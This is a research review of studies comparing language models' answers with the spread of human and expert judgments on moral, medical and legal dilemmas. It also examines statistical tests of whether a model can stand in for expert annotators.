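*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, such as not paying for a brother's graduate school, and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and might have memorised the verdicts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the posts. They kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma, in which ordinary commenters called the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable.

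Russo and colleagues put each dilemma to ten models, as many times as there were human judgments of it, and measured the gap between each model's share of "acceptable" answers and the human share. With two options, this gap is the total variation distance. The average gap ranged from 0.23 for OpenAI's o1 to 0.34 for DBRX, an open model.

These averages are worse than they look, because even the best model barely beat two simple baselines. The dilemmas are split almost evenly among five bands of consensus, from 50–60% agreement up to 90–100%. On such a set, a program that tossed a coin for every answer would be about 0.25 away from people on average, and so would a program that always gave the majority answer.

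The models' answers were close to people's on the dilemmas with the most agreement, so they were not answering at random. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap between the GPT models and people was about 0.34, equivalent to a model answering 84–16 where people split 50–50. Even the best models often settled on a single verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always sides with the majority differs from the human split by 0.05 when 95% of people agree and by 0.45 when 55% do, even though its behaviour is the same in both cases. The rising gap is therefore evidence that models stay decisive when people are divided, but not that they reason worse about hard dilemmas.

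*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) also found that models sometimes departed from the majority. It compared nine models with people from earlier experiments who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The paper describes these people as mostly Western and educated, and does not indicate that they were clinicians. In one comparison with 150 people, the models agreed with the human majority when one patient was better on every attribute. On pairs designed to be controversial, most models repeatedly chose the patient the majority had rejected. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

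On several of these pairs, most models consistently gave the minority's answer, so they did not represent even the largest group.

### One answer instead of several

Dickerson and colleagues measured consistency with 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Across these pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time. The models each answered every pair 60 times and departed from their usual choices between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. Models were about as consistent on the clinical dilemmas mentioned earlier, where the entropy of their answers was near zero.

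But a model can repeat an answer without having a stable preference. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, was the most variable of the nine, yet it gave the same answer in all 60 runs on half of the pairs. Its preferred patient changed on 36% of the pairs when the researchers described patient B before patient A, and on the same proportion when it answered each question without seeing the earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, never changed its preferred patient. An evaluator who repeated a single wording 60 times would have missed this difference between the two models. In every model that did change, nearly all the changes came on pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependants.

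Some models also followed stricter rules than people did. In another experiment, 289 people compared eight types of patient, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age first, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. This is called a lexicographic rule, because the other attributes matter only when the patients are the same age. When their ages differ, no advantage in drinking or health can make the choice close.

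To test whether the models had lacked a way to express doubt, Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most of the models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed the results for a few models, but indecision stayed rare.

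### The right centre with the wrong spread

On a hold-or-discharge question, the share of "hold" answers determines both the average answer and the spread. But when the answer is a quantity, a model can get the typical answer right and the spread wrong, or the reverse.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, show both. They recruited 500 members of the public online and asked them for 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half gave the amount they thought legally reasonable, a standard that calls for judgment rather than a fixed rule, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The researchers then asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amounts, 20 times each. They compared the two sets of "reasonable" answers in three ways:

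- For spread, they measured how far each answer lay from the median of its own group and compared the average distances (the Brown–Forsythe test).
- For location, they estimated the chance that a random model answer $M$ exceeds a random human answer $H$, counting ties as half: $P(M>H)+\frac{1}{2}P(M=H)$. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to answer higher (the Brunner–Munzel test).
- For the distribution as a whole, they found the largest gap between the shares of people and models answering at or below any given number (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test).

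Spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, location on 19, and the whole distribution on 23. Only the spread differed on four questions, and only the location on three. The table gives an example of each, followed by two questions on which both differed. Its last two columns give the median distance of an answer from its own group's median.

| Question | Chance that a model's answer is higher | Typical deviation, people | Typical deviation, models |
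|---|---|---|---|
| Loud events a year at a football field near homes | 0.52 | 5 | 2 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 0.79 | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 0.17 | 5 | 2 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 0.94 | 8 | 60 |

On loud events, the models' answers centred on about the same point as people's but varied less. On trials, the models' answers varied as much as people's, but the models' median was 12 weeks and people's was 6.

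Models usually varied less than people. Almost all of them gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, which Patel and colleagues describe as treating a standard like a rule. Of the 22 questions for which they list typical deviations, models varied less than people on 13, more on five, and equally on four.

In the five exceptions, the spread may come from disagreement between models rather than varied answers from any single model, because the researchers pooled all 26 models. If half of the models always answered 30 days and half always answered 150, the pooled answers would be widely spread even though no model ever changed its answer. The significance tests also treat the roughly 500 model answers per question as independent, although each model gave up to 20 of them. This makes the smaller differences look more certain than they are, but it could hardly explain the largest ones.

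Patel and colleagues conclude that models broadly track human judgments and often stay within the human range, which is fair for most questions. Their claim that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one is too generous. The median model answer would allow an immigrant to be detained for 90 days, compared with 10 days for the median human answer. Checking whether answers fall within the human range can also miss smaller shifts in the same direction. Model answers would let an employer bar a former employee from working for competitors for 12 months, compared with 6 in human answers, and would have a car maker spend 5% of its profits on safety, compared with 15%. Many of these model answers match an answer that some person gave, but together they favour governments and companies.

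The study with experts, *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), separates centre from spread more sharply. It used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts in anthropology, economics or investment identified which of the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory each person expressed most strongly. The experts' agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39.

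Four open models did the same task under eight combinations of prompt wording and transcript length. Kostina and colleagues compared each model's average profile of values with the experts' using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. For each value, they measured spread as the standard deviation across prompts for a model and across people for the experts. They used a rank correlation to check whether each model varied most on the same values as the experts.

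| | Similarity to experts' average profile | Median spread | Match in which values varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Experts | – | 0.25 | – |

Qwen came closest to the experts' average profile. DeepSeek matched the size of their spread almost exactly, but its average profile was the least like theirs. Its answers under different prompts barely agreed (alpha was 0.13), and it scored 25 out of 100 for picking the right three values, compared with 58 for a typical expert judged against the others. DeepSeek therefore probably matched the size of the experts' spread more through inconsistency than through sensitivity to ambiguous interviews.

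The ranking on spread is uncertain because there were only 12 interviews. The 95% interval for the experts' own figure runs from 0.16 to 0.34, which includes every model's figure except Llama's. Variation between prompts also differs from variation between people. And the experts were judging which values someone else had expressed, which is closer to the language tasks described earlier than to deciding whether to hold a patient. The comparison still supports reporting the centre, the size of the spread and its location separately, because no model did best on all three.

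### Unnecessary medical tests

A 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* seems at first to contradict the finding that models are too uniform. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that six leading models did well overall but faltered where doctors themselves disagree. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit based the cases on recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against low-value tests and treatments. They turned 15 of these recommendations into 225 scenarios, according to the Hebrew article *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (Blizovsky, 2026). Some scenarios needed no intervention, and parallel ones included added details that justified it.

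The models advised against unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and against necessary care in only 0.6%. But they recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses and unnecessary thyroid ultrasounds for small nodules found by chance in 42.8%.

The study uses the campaign's advice as a gold label, so it counts every recommendation to order the ultrasound as an error. It would do so even if about 43% of doctors would also order the ultrasound, in which case the models as a group would have matched the doctors' spread. Testing whether the models reproduced medical disagreement would require doctors' answers to the same scenarios.

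The 42.8% may also combine models that nearly always recommend the scan with others that rarely do. Swan quotes Guy Laban, one of the researchers, as warning that chatbots differed on the same cases, with rates of unnecessary recommendations ranging from below 10% to 80%. Someone who consulted only one chatbot would see little sign of this disagreement.

### Why are the answers so narrow?

Some of the narrowness in models' answers is expected, because one person who answered the same question 60 times would also mostly repeat themselves. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed model answers everybody who asks, so its repeated answers are what a population of users receives. This makes it relevant to compare the model's spread with the human spread, but it doesn't mean the model is malfunctioning when it repeats itself.

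The temperature setting accounts for a little of the gap between models and people. All ten models that Russo and colleagues tested were closer to people at a temperature of 1 than at 0. GPT-4o-mini's gap, for example, fell from 0.34 to 0.25. Raising the temperature further may not help much. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o still gave the same answer in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 kidney pairs. This can happen because, under the temperature formula, a model with a 99.9–0.1 split between two answers at a temperature of 1 still has a split of about 97–3 at 2.

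Preference training is a more promising explanation. In this stage, developers reward a model for answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. Suppose the raters divide like the doctors, so that "hold" earns a reward of 1 from 56% of them and "discharge" earns it from 44%. If the model says "hold" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.56q + 0.44(1-q) = 0.44 + 0.12q$$

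The expected reward is highest when $q$ is 1, so a model trained only for reward should always say "hold". Training a model to predict text instead minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. During reward training, developers often also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. With a standard penalty of strength $\beta$, training multiplies the earlier odds of "hold" by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. If the model started at 56–44 and $\beta$ is 0.05, it ends at about 93–7.

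That is only an argument about incentives. The most direct evidence is the OLMo-2 result described earlier, but the task in that study was to follow stated percentages rather than to make value judgments. The distance also grew at every stage of later training, so preference training can't be the whole cause.

Further training can also widen a model's answers again. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people and tested them on 1,320 other decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen3 14B, correctly predicted 58% of the two-option decisions before training and 77% afterwards, about as good as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. None of the four models had chosen the coin-flip option before this training, but all of them used it afterwards.

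But like DeepSeek in the interview study, they often flipped the coin on the wrong decisions, even though their overall amount of uncertainty was roughly right. More than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped. Some of these misses were probably unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person deciding.

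Russo and colleagues suggest another cause, that models draw on too few values. The ten values that models mentioned most when explaining their verdicts made up 82% of all their mentions, and autonomy alone made up 22%. For people, the top ten made up only 35%. The researchers then gave a model a different value profile on each call, drawn from the values commenters had mentioned on similar topics. The average gap fell to 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best previous method, which pooled several models' answers.

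Giving the models different ages and genders to imitate did not beat the best plain models, and neither did profiles built from six broad moral categories, so the content of the value profiles seems to matter. However, the value profiles came from the same commenters whose judgments the models were trying to match, which may have made the task easier. The reported gap of 5 points on the most divided dilemmas also looks too small. With about 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss by about 7 points through chance. The experiment shows that varied values can produce varied verdicts, but it does not show that a shortage of values made the original verdicts uniform.

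Shared training data could explain why different models resemble one another. Patel and colleagues list overlapping web text, similar designs and similar training methods as likely causes, but did not test them. The evidence that models resemble one another is mixed. Pooling several models reduced the average gap on the Reddit dilemmas only to 0.22, from 0.23 for the best single model, so the models probably tended to give the same verdicts. On the kidney pairs, some models favoured the patient with more dependants and others the patient with fewer. Shared data cannot be the main reason that one model keeps giving the same answer, because the data contain plenty of disagreement.

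### Which models have researchers tested?

All four comparisons used models that are now at least a generation old, and none included a model released in 2026. The newest models were OpenAI's o3-mini in the Reddit study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 in the kidney study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, in the legal study. The interview study used only open models from 2024 and 2025.

They also show no clear trend that could be extended to current models. On the Reddit dilemmas, the reasoning model o1 was only slightly closer to people than GPT-4o-mini was (0.23 versus 0.25). On the kidney pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from its usual choice 3.6% of the time and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 2.0% of the time, while people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time.

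## How can one test whether a model could pass as one of the experts?

A doctor's own vote counts toward the panel's split, so the doctor looks slightly closer to the panel than an outsider with the same views would. To compare the model fairly, the evaluator removes one doctor and checks how well that doctor's answers and the model's answers each fit those of the other 24. If the model fits about as well as the doctors do, someone who saw only the answers would have little reason to single it out.

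Three recent statistical tests build on this idea. They were designed to show when a language model can replace paid annotators, and some choices that suit that purpose work less well for judging whether a model's advice falls within the range of what experts advise.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each expert separately:

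1. Remove expert $j$. For each case, find the share of the remaining experts who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as expert $j$.
2. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the proportion of cases where the model's share is at least as high as the expert's, and $\rho_j^h$ the proportion where the expert's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a margin in the model's favour. This is a one-sided paired t-test on the case-by-case results.
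4. Repeat for every expert, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the proportion of experts for whom the test succeeds. The model passes if the winning rate is at least one half.

The test requires at least three annotators and at least 30 cases, the minimum for a reliable t-test. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 cases.

They recommend a margin of 0.1 when the humans are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts. The margin is larger for experts partly because experts cost more, so a researcher gains more by replacing them. That makes sense when deciding whom to hire, but it gives a model more leeway when it is compared with experts such as doctors. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's judgment is within the expert range has no obvious reason to give the model more leeway because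 it is cheaper.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the size of the discount. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of discounts with four models on ten datasets. The models passed almost everywhere with discounts above 0.3 and failed almost everywhere with discounts below 0.05.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with the recommended margins and a suitable prompt. In the dataset closest to this report's subject, four experts assessed the emotional support that language models offered to queer young people. GPT-4o had a winning rate of 0.75 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a rate of 0. When Calderon and colleagues tested ten qualities of the support separately, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on four other qualities, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

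### Three doctors and five cases

A small invented example shows how the comparisons work.

| Case | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 2 | Hold | Discharge | Hold | Hold |
| 3 | Discharge | Discharge | Discharge | Hold |
| 4 | Hold | Hold | Discharge | Hold |
| 5 | Discharge | Hold | Discharge | Discharge |

The test first removes Doctor B and compares both B and the model with the remaining doctors, A and C. On cases 2 and 5, the model agrees with both doctors and B agrees with neither, so the model does better. On case 3, B agrees with both and the model with neither, so B does better. Case 1 is a tie because everyone agrees. Case 4 is a tie because A and C disagree, and any answer matches exactly one of them. The model therefore does at least as well as B on four of the five cases, and B does at least as well as the model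 on three.

| Doctor removed | Model at least as good, $\rho_j^f$ | Doctor at least as good, $\rho_j^h$ | Doctor's figure minus 0.2 | Model ahead after the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |

The model does better than two of the three doctors, but five cases are too few to establish this. The p-values are about 0.17 for B and 0.28 for C, so the winning rate is 0 and the model fails the test.

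Suppose the same pattern repeats ten times, giving 50 cases. The p-values fall to about 0.0002 and 0.016, both remain significant after the correction, and the model passes with a winning rate of two thirds. Yet in ten of the 50 cases, it would hold a patient whom all three doctors would discharge. It passes despite these errors because it sides with the majority whenever the doctors are divided. With a margin of 0.1, it would no longer beat C and would fail.

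Always giving the panel's majority answer is the best possible strategy on this test. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on questions with fixed options, a model that does this never does worse than any expert on any case. Every doctor on a panel of 25 may dissent at least once, so the model with the highest score may agree with the majority more often than any of the experts it is supposed to resemble.

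### Must the model be as good, or the same?

Whether that is a problem depends on what the evaluator wants to establish. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to be indistinguishable from a person. In their Statistical Turing Test, the model replaces each annotator in turn, and the evaluator uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the group's agreement changes. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

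The three doctors in the example have an alpha of 0.25. Replacing A with the model lowers it to −0.04, replacing B raises it to 0.48, and replacing C lowers it to 0.16. The average after replacement is 0.20, a drop of about 0.05. The evaluator then has to interpret this change, and three claims about it are easy to confuse.

A non-inferiority test supports the claim that agreement has not dropped by more than a margin fixed in advance, but it permits any increase. An equivalence test supports the stronger claim that agreement has neither dropped nor risen by more than the margin. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and a non-significant result means only that the data did not rule out that assumption.

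The table applies all three to invented results, with a margin of 0.08. The range in brackets is a 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Change in agreement | Difference detected? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.15) | No | No | No |
| 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.05 (−0.07 to −0.03) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
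| 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) | Yes | Yes | No |

The result in the top row might come from a test with 20 cases. An evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference between the model and the doctors", although the data are compatible with a disastrous drop of 0.25. This result is easier to get with fewer cases, so someone who wanted a model to look like an expert could collect very little data. In the third row, the evaluator has detected a real difference and also shown that it is small. Although a "significant" difference sounds worse, this is much better evidence that the model is within range.

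The same caution applies to tests like Chandak and colleagues', which measure the distance between value profiles. If a model's distance is not significantly larger than the doctors', the model may be similar to them, or the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

The Statistical Turing Test requires both one-sided tests to succeed, so it is a test of equivalence. Its margin is the difference between the alphas of two separate groups of people who judged the same items, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5. The test therefore needs at least four annotators, two in each group, and He and colleagues ask for at least 80 items.

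GPT-4o mini was tested on film ratings and on whether political statements about COVID-19 were true. On the film ratings, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, the margin was 0.025, and the model passed (p = 0.004). On the political statements, it failed (p = 0.155), although alpha changed only from 0.098 to 0.100.

He and colleagues conclude that the model can stand in for people when the task is about preferences but not when it requires knowledge. The model avoided "true" and "false" and kept to the middle category more than people did, which is some evidence of a difference. The failed equivalence test adds very little to that evidence, because such a test, like a test for a difference, can fail simply because the data are inadequate. The margin averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten runs, so in some runs it was probably too close to zero for anything to pass.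 Replacing a person's answers with random ones lowered alpha only to 0.090 and came nearer to passing (p = 0.092) than the model did. The 43 people barely agreed with one another, so replacing one of them barely changes alpha.

Another problem is that the p-values for the film ratings tended to fall as more random resamples were drawn from the same data. Resampling adds no new answers, so it should make a p-value steadier without steadily lowering it, yet He and colleagues treat the fall as a sign of stability. The p-values probably fell because the formula uses the number of resampled alphas as its sample size.

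### Replacing one answer per case

Both tests require a record of who gave which answer. They work best when the same people judge every case, but busy doctors may each have time for only a few. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by replacing single answers instead of whole people.

AltRA-Test needs at least three human answers to each case. The evaluator draws a random sample of cases, with repeats allowed, and picks $k$ human answers for each one, normally three, to form an all-human panel. The evaluator then swaps one answer per case for the model's and computes alpha for both panels. Repeating this process a few hundred times (a bootstrap) gives a range of values for the change in agreement, $R_m - R_h$, where $R_h$ is the alpha of the human panel and $R_m$ that of the mixed panel.

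Each time, the evaluator adds a margin to the change:

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1-R_h)$$

The constant $c$ is 0.1 by default. Omar and colleagues chose that value for panels of three, so $k_c$ is 3. At that size, the mixed panel may have up to 10% more disagreement than the human one. The fraction $k_c/k$ shrinks the margin for larger panels, because changing one answer in ten affects agreement less than changing one in three. The model passes if the change plus the margin is above zero in at least about 95% of the samples. This is a non-inferiority test, so a model that raises agreement can also pass.

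In the example with three doctors, the margin is 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075, and the average drop of 0.05 is within it. Five cases would still be too few for the model to pass, but with enough cases in the same proportions it would, again despite contradicting a unanimous panel a fifth of the time. Its agreement with the majority on the divided cases offsets those contradictions.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every kind of input, which left 201 combinations. With the default prompt, which has the model reason before answering, models passed in 71 of them (35%). With whichever prompt suited each model best, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

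The results depended mostly on the dataset. Every model passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer seemed. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model's answers raised agreement. On Scruples, a dataset of moral judgments about real-life anecdotes, human alpha was 0.38, and swapping in answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45.

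A rise like this helps anyone who wants reliable labels, but it also means that the model is unlike a typical person. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, found something similar with experts who ranked AI answers to business problems. An AI judge's rankings correlated with individual experts' rankings at 0.47 to 0.51 (1 means identical rankings), while the experts' rankings correlated with one another at only 0.34 to 0.43. But the judge scored the best answers higher and the worst answers lower than the experts did, and Arnal and colleagues call its better correlation an artifact. A judge that makes few random errors can agree with each expert more than another expert would and still score in a way that no expert does.

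Omar and colleagues provide an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, but it needs a lot of data. When they simulated a model exactly as error-prone as the people, it passed in only 7% of runs with 100 cases, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. Fifty medical dilemmas would therefore be far too few.

The ordinary version is less demanding. In simulations with four possible answers and 200 cases, models that made fewer errors than people passed 98% of the time, and models that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. With only two possible answers, as in hold-or-discharge cases, models that made fewer errors than people passed 82% of the time. Each simulated case has a correct answer that people and models observe imperfectly. The check on real data, in which models classified photographs, also assumes correct answers. Eight of the nine model–prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as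 people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. These results are good evidence that the test works when cases have correct answers, but they are less relevant when doctors disagree because they weigh liberty and safety differently.

| | Alternative Annotator Test | Statistical Turing Test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of test | Non-inferiority | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
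| What the evaluator compares | Model and each held-out person | Average agreement before and after replacing each person | Agreement before and after swapping one answer per case |
| Minimum number of people | 3 | 4, in two groups | 3 per case |
| Recommended cases | 50–100 | At least 80 | At least 100 |
| Margin | Fixed: 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 | A fraction of the gap between two human groups | 10% of human disagreement, for panels of three |

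Whether a model passes can depend on the test. Omar and colleagues ran all three tests on DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Of 11 models, nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test with a margin of 0.1, four passed AltRA-Test, and two passed the Statistical Turing Test. Gemma 3 12B failed the Statistical Turing Test (p = 0.08) but clearly passed when Omar and colleagues removed the penalty for raising agreement. Across nine datasets, the results of the Alternative Annotator Test and AltRA-Test matched in 68 of 94 comparisons. A report that a model "passed as an expert" should therefore name the test and the margin.

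### When the experts hardly agree

Calderon and colleagues say low agreement usually makes their test harder to pass, because the remaining experts give no consistent signal and the t-test rarely reaches significance. A model can still pass if the annotators are weak enough. In AltRA-Test, low agreement makes passing easier because the margin grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that answered at random. It never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6–12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62–92% when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

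This is a serious restriction for value judgments, because evaluators deliberately choose divisive cases. Suppose every case splits 25 doctors 14–11, with the majority favouring the hold in half of the cases and discharge in the other half. About 51% of pairs of doctors disagree on each case, compared with 50% expected by chance, so alpha is about −0.03. A model that tossed a coin could easily pass. Adding clear-cut cases would solve the statistical problem, raising alpha to about 0.49 if half the cases were unanimous. But the model would then pass or fail mainly on the clear-cut cases, so the result would show little about how it handles dilemmas.

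None of the tests can detect an error that the model shares with the experts. If involuntary holds make some patients less safe, as Emanuel and colleagues found in Pennsylvania, a model that recommends those holds as readily as doctors do would match their judgments well, while a better-informed model might not. In one simulation by Omar and colleagues, the people tended towards the same wrong answer. Models that made fewer errors than people always passed when they shared this tendency, but passed 91% of the time when they didn't, because being right more often made them agree with the people less.

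Minority views are a more fundamental problem. AltRA-Test is meant to protect the signal that annotators share, and in a pool with a large and a small group, most of that signal comes from the large one. Omar and colleagues simulated models that followed one group or the other. Models that ignored the smaller group passed easily, but when the larger group dominated, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they represented its views more accurately than its own members did.

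The suggested remedy is to run the test separately within each group and, if the purpose calls for it, require the model to pass in all of them. Omar and colleagues did this with DICES-350, using 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Four models had passed with the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna all failed among the 22 Latinx annotators.

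Omar and colleagues say that the separate tests expose a mismatch that pooling had averaged out. That may be right, since three models failed in the same group. But all the failures were narrow, and a model that has to pass 13 tests is quite likely to fail one by chance. To settle the matter, someone would need to repeat the test with new Latinx annotators.

A hospital could use the same approach to test a model separately against psychiatrists who work on inpatient wards and those who don't. It would need at least three answers per case from each group, and it would have to decide beforehand which groups matter. The test would still miss views that cut across those groups. Looking for unusual answers instead of using group labels does not solve this, because, as Omar and colleagues point out, an unusual answer may come from a minority perspective or from a mistake.

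### Is one expert in 25 enough?

These tests all measure a pattern across many cases, so a single recommendation needs a separate check. Suppose the model recommends discharge in the case where the doctors split 24–1.

One approach is to treat the model as a 26th doctor. The case then has 26 answers, two of which are "discharge". If nothing distinguishes the model from the doctors, the chance that it gave one of those two answers is 2 in 26, or 7.7%. That is above the usual 5% cutoff, so the model's answer does not count as outside the doctors' range. If no doctor had chosen discharge, the chance would be 1 in 26, or 3.8%, and the answer would fall just outside the range. The result therefore depends on one doctor's vote, which may have been a slip. Rarity is also only a rough guide to whether an answer is defensible.

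A minimum-support threshold is simpler. If the evaluator sets it at a tenth of the panel, as in the earlier example, an answer needs support from at least three of the 25 doctors. This filters out isolated slips, but also any serious view that only one or two doctors hold. The evaluator should first ask rare dissenters to check their own answers, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, and should set the threshold before seeing the model's answers.

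Medicine has an older way of handling divided panels. In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, developed in the 1980s, a panel of usually nine experts rates a treatment for a particular kind of patient from 1 to 9. A rating of 1–3 means the treatment is inappropriate, and 7–9 means it is appropriate. The experts rate privately, discuss their differences and rate again. If at least three experts in a panel of nine rate the treatment 1–3 and at least three rate it 7–9, the panel is in disagreement and the treatment counts as "uncertain", whatever the median rating.

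For panels of other sizes, one version of the rule uses the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. If $m$ is the midpoint between those percentiles, the panel disagrees when

$$P_{70}-P_{30} > 2.35 + 1.5\,|m-5|$$

Suppose each doctor who would hold the patient rates the hold 8, and each doctor who would discharge rates it 2. On the 14–11 case, the percentiles are 2 and 8, so the gap is 6, the midpoint is 5 and the limit is 2.35. The gap exceeds the limit, so the panel disagrees. On the 24–1 case, both percentiles are 8 and the gap is 0, so the panel agrees that the hold is appropriate, and the dissenter has no effect on the result.

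| Doctors for hold–discharge | Discharge passes if one doctor is enough | Discharge passes at 10% support | RAND/UCLA result for the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–11 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| 18–7 | Yes | Yes | Appropriate |
| 22–3 | Yes | Yes | Appropriate |
| 24–1 | Yes | No | Appropriate |

With these ratings, the panel counts as divided only if at least eight of the 25 experts dissent. The RAND/UCLA rule is stricter than a support threshold because it identifies treatments on which the panel has no common position, whereas the threshold determines whether enough experts back a particular answer. In the 18–7 case, it is reasonable to say both that the panel as a whole considers the hold appropriate and that a model recommending discharge has substantial support among the experts.

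The rating scale may be more useful here than the rule, because a vote records only which option a doctor prefers. Two doctors who both vote to hold the patient might rate discharge very differently. One might rate the hold 8 and discharge 6, meaning that discharge is weaker but acceptable, while the other might rate discharge 1, meaning that it would be dangerous. If 24 doctors prefer the hold but most of them rate discharge 5 or 6, a model that recommends discharge is much easier to defend than it appears from the 24–1 vote alone.

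## What happened when twelve models were compared with a panel of doctors?

A doctor's votes on fifty different dilemmas are much better evidence of their priorities than a single vote on the psychiatric patient. Chandak and colleagues used them to build ValuePrism, an instrument that estimates how much weight a decision-maker gives to each of four values. It then checks whether a language model's weights are unusual compared with those of a panel of doctors.

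The study had two forerunners. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) called for an international effort to collect data on the decisions people make in medicine and the decisions they think are right. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) tried a narrower version of the method by having five commercial models compare invented blood-sugar records for people with type 1 diabetes. ValuePrism itself first appeared in May 2026 as *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*. The November version has a panel of 25 doctors instead of 20 and makes more cautious claims.

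### Fifty dilemmas with two options

Each ValuePrism case describes a patient and offers two recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. She could survive, perhaps with severe disability, and her parents want treatment to continue. The doctor must either place a new central line and continue intensive care, or remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care. Neither a time-limited trial nor a transfer is available, and hospital policy and state law permit either option.

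GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted the cases from published ones and tagged each option as promoting, violating or neutral toward four values:

- autonomy, respecting the patient's wishes
- beneficence, acting for the patient's good
- nonmaleficence, avoiding foreseeable harm
- justice, treating people fairly and sharing resources fairly

Every case had to involve at least two of the values, and neither option could be better in every respect. One physician approved, edited or rejected each draft, and a second then approved or rejected it without seeing the first one's assessment. They rejected 60 of the 110 drafts. Of the 50 cases that remained, physicians edited 48% and revised the tags in 36%. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, which could have given it an advantage, but it finished furthest from the doctors.

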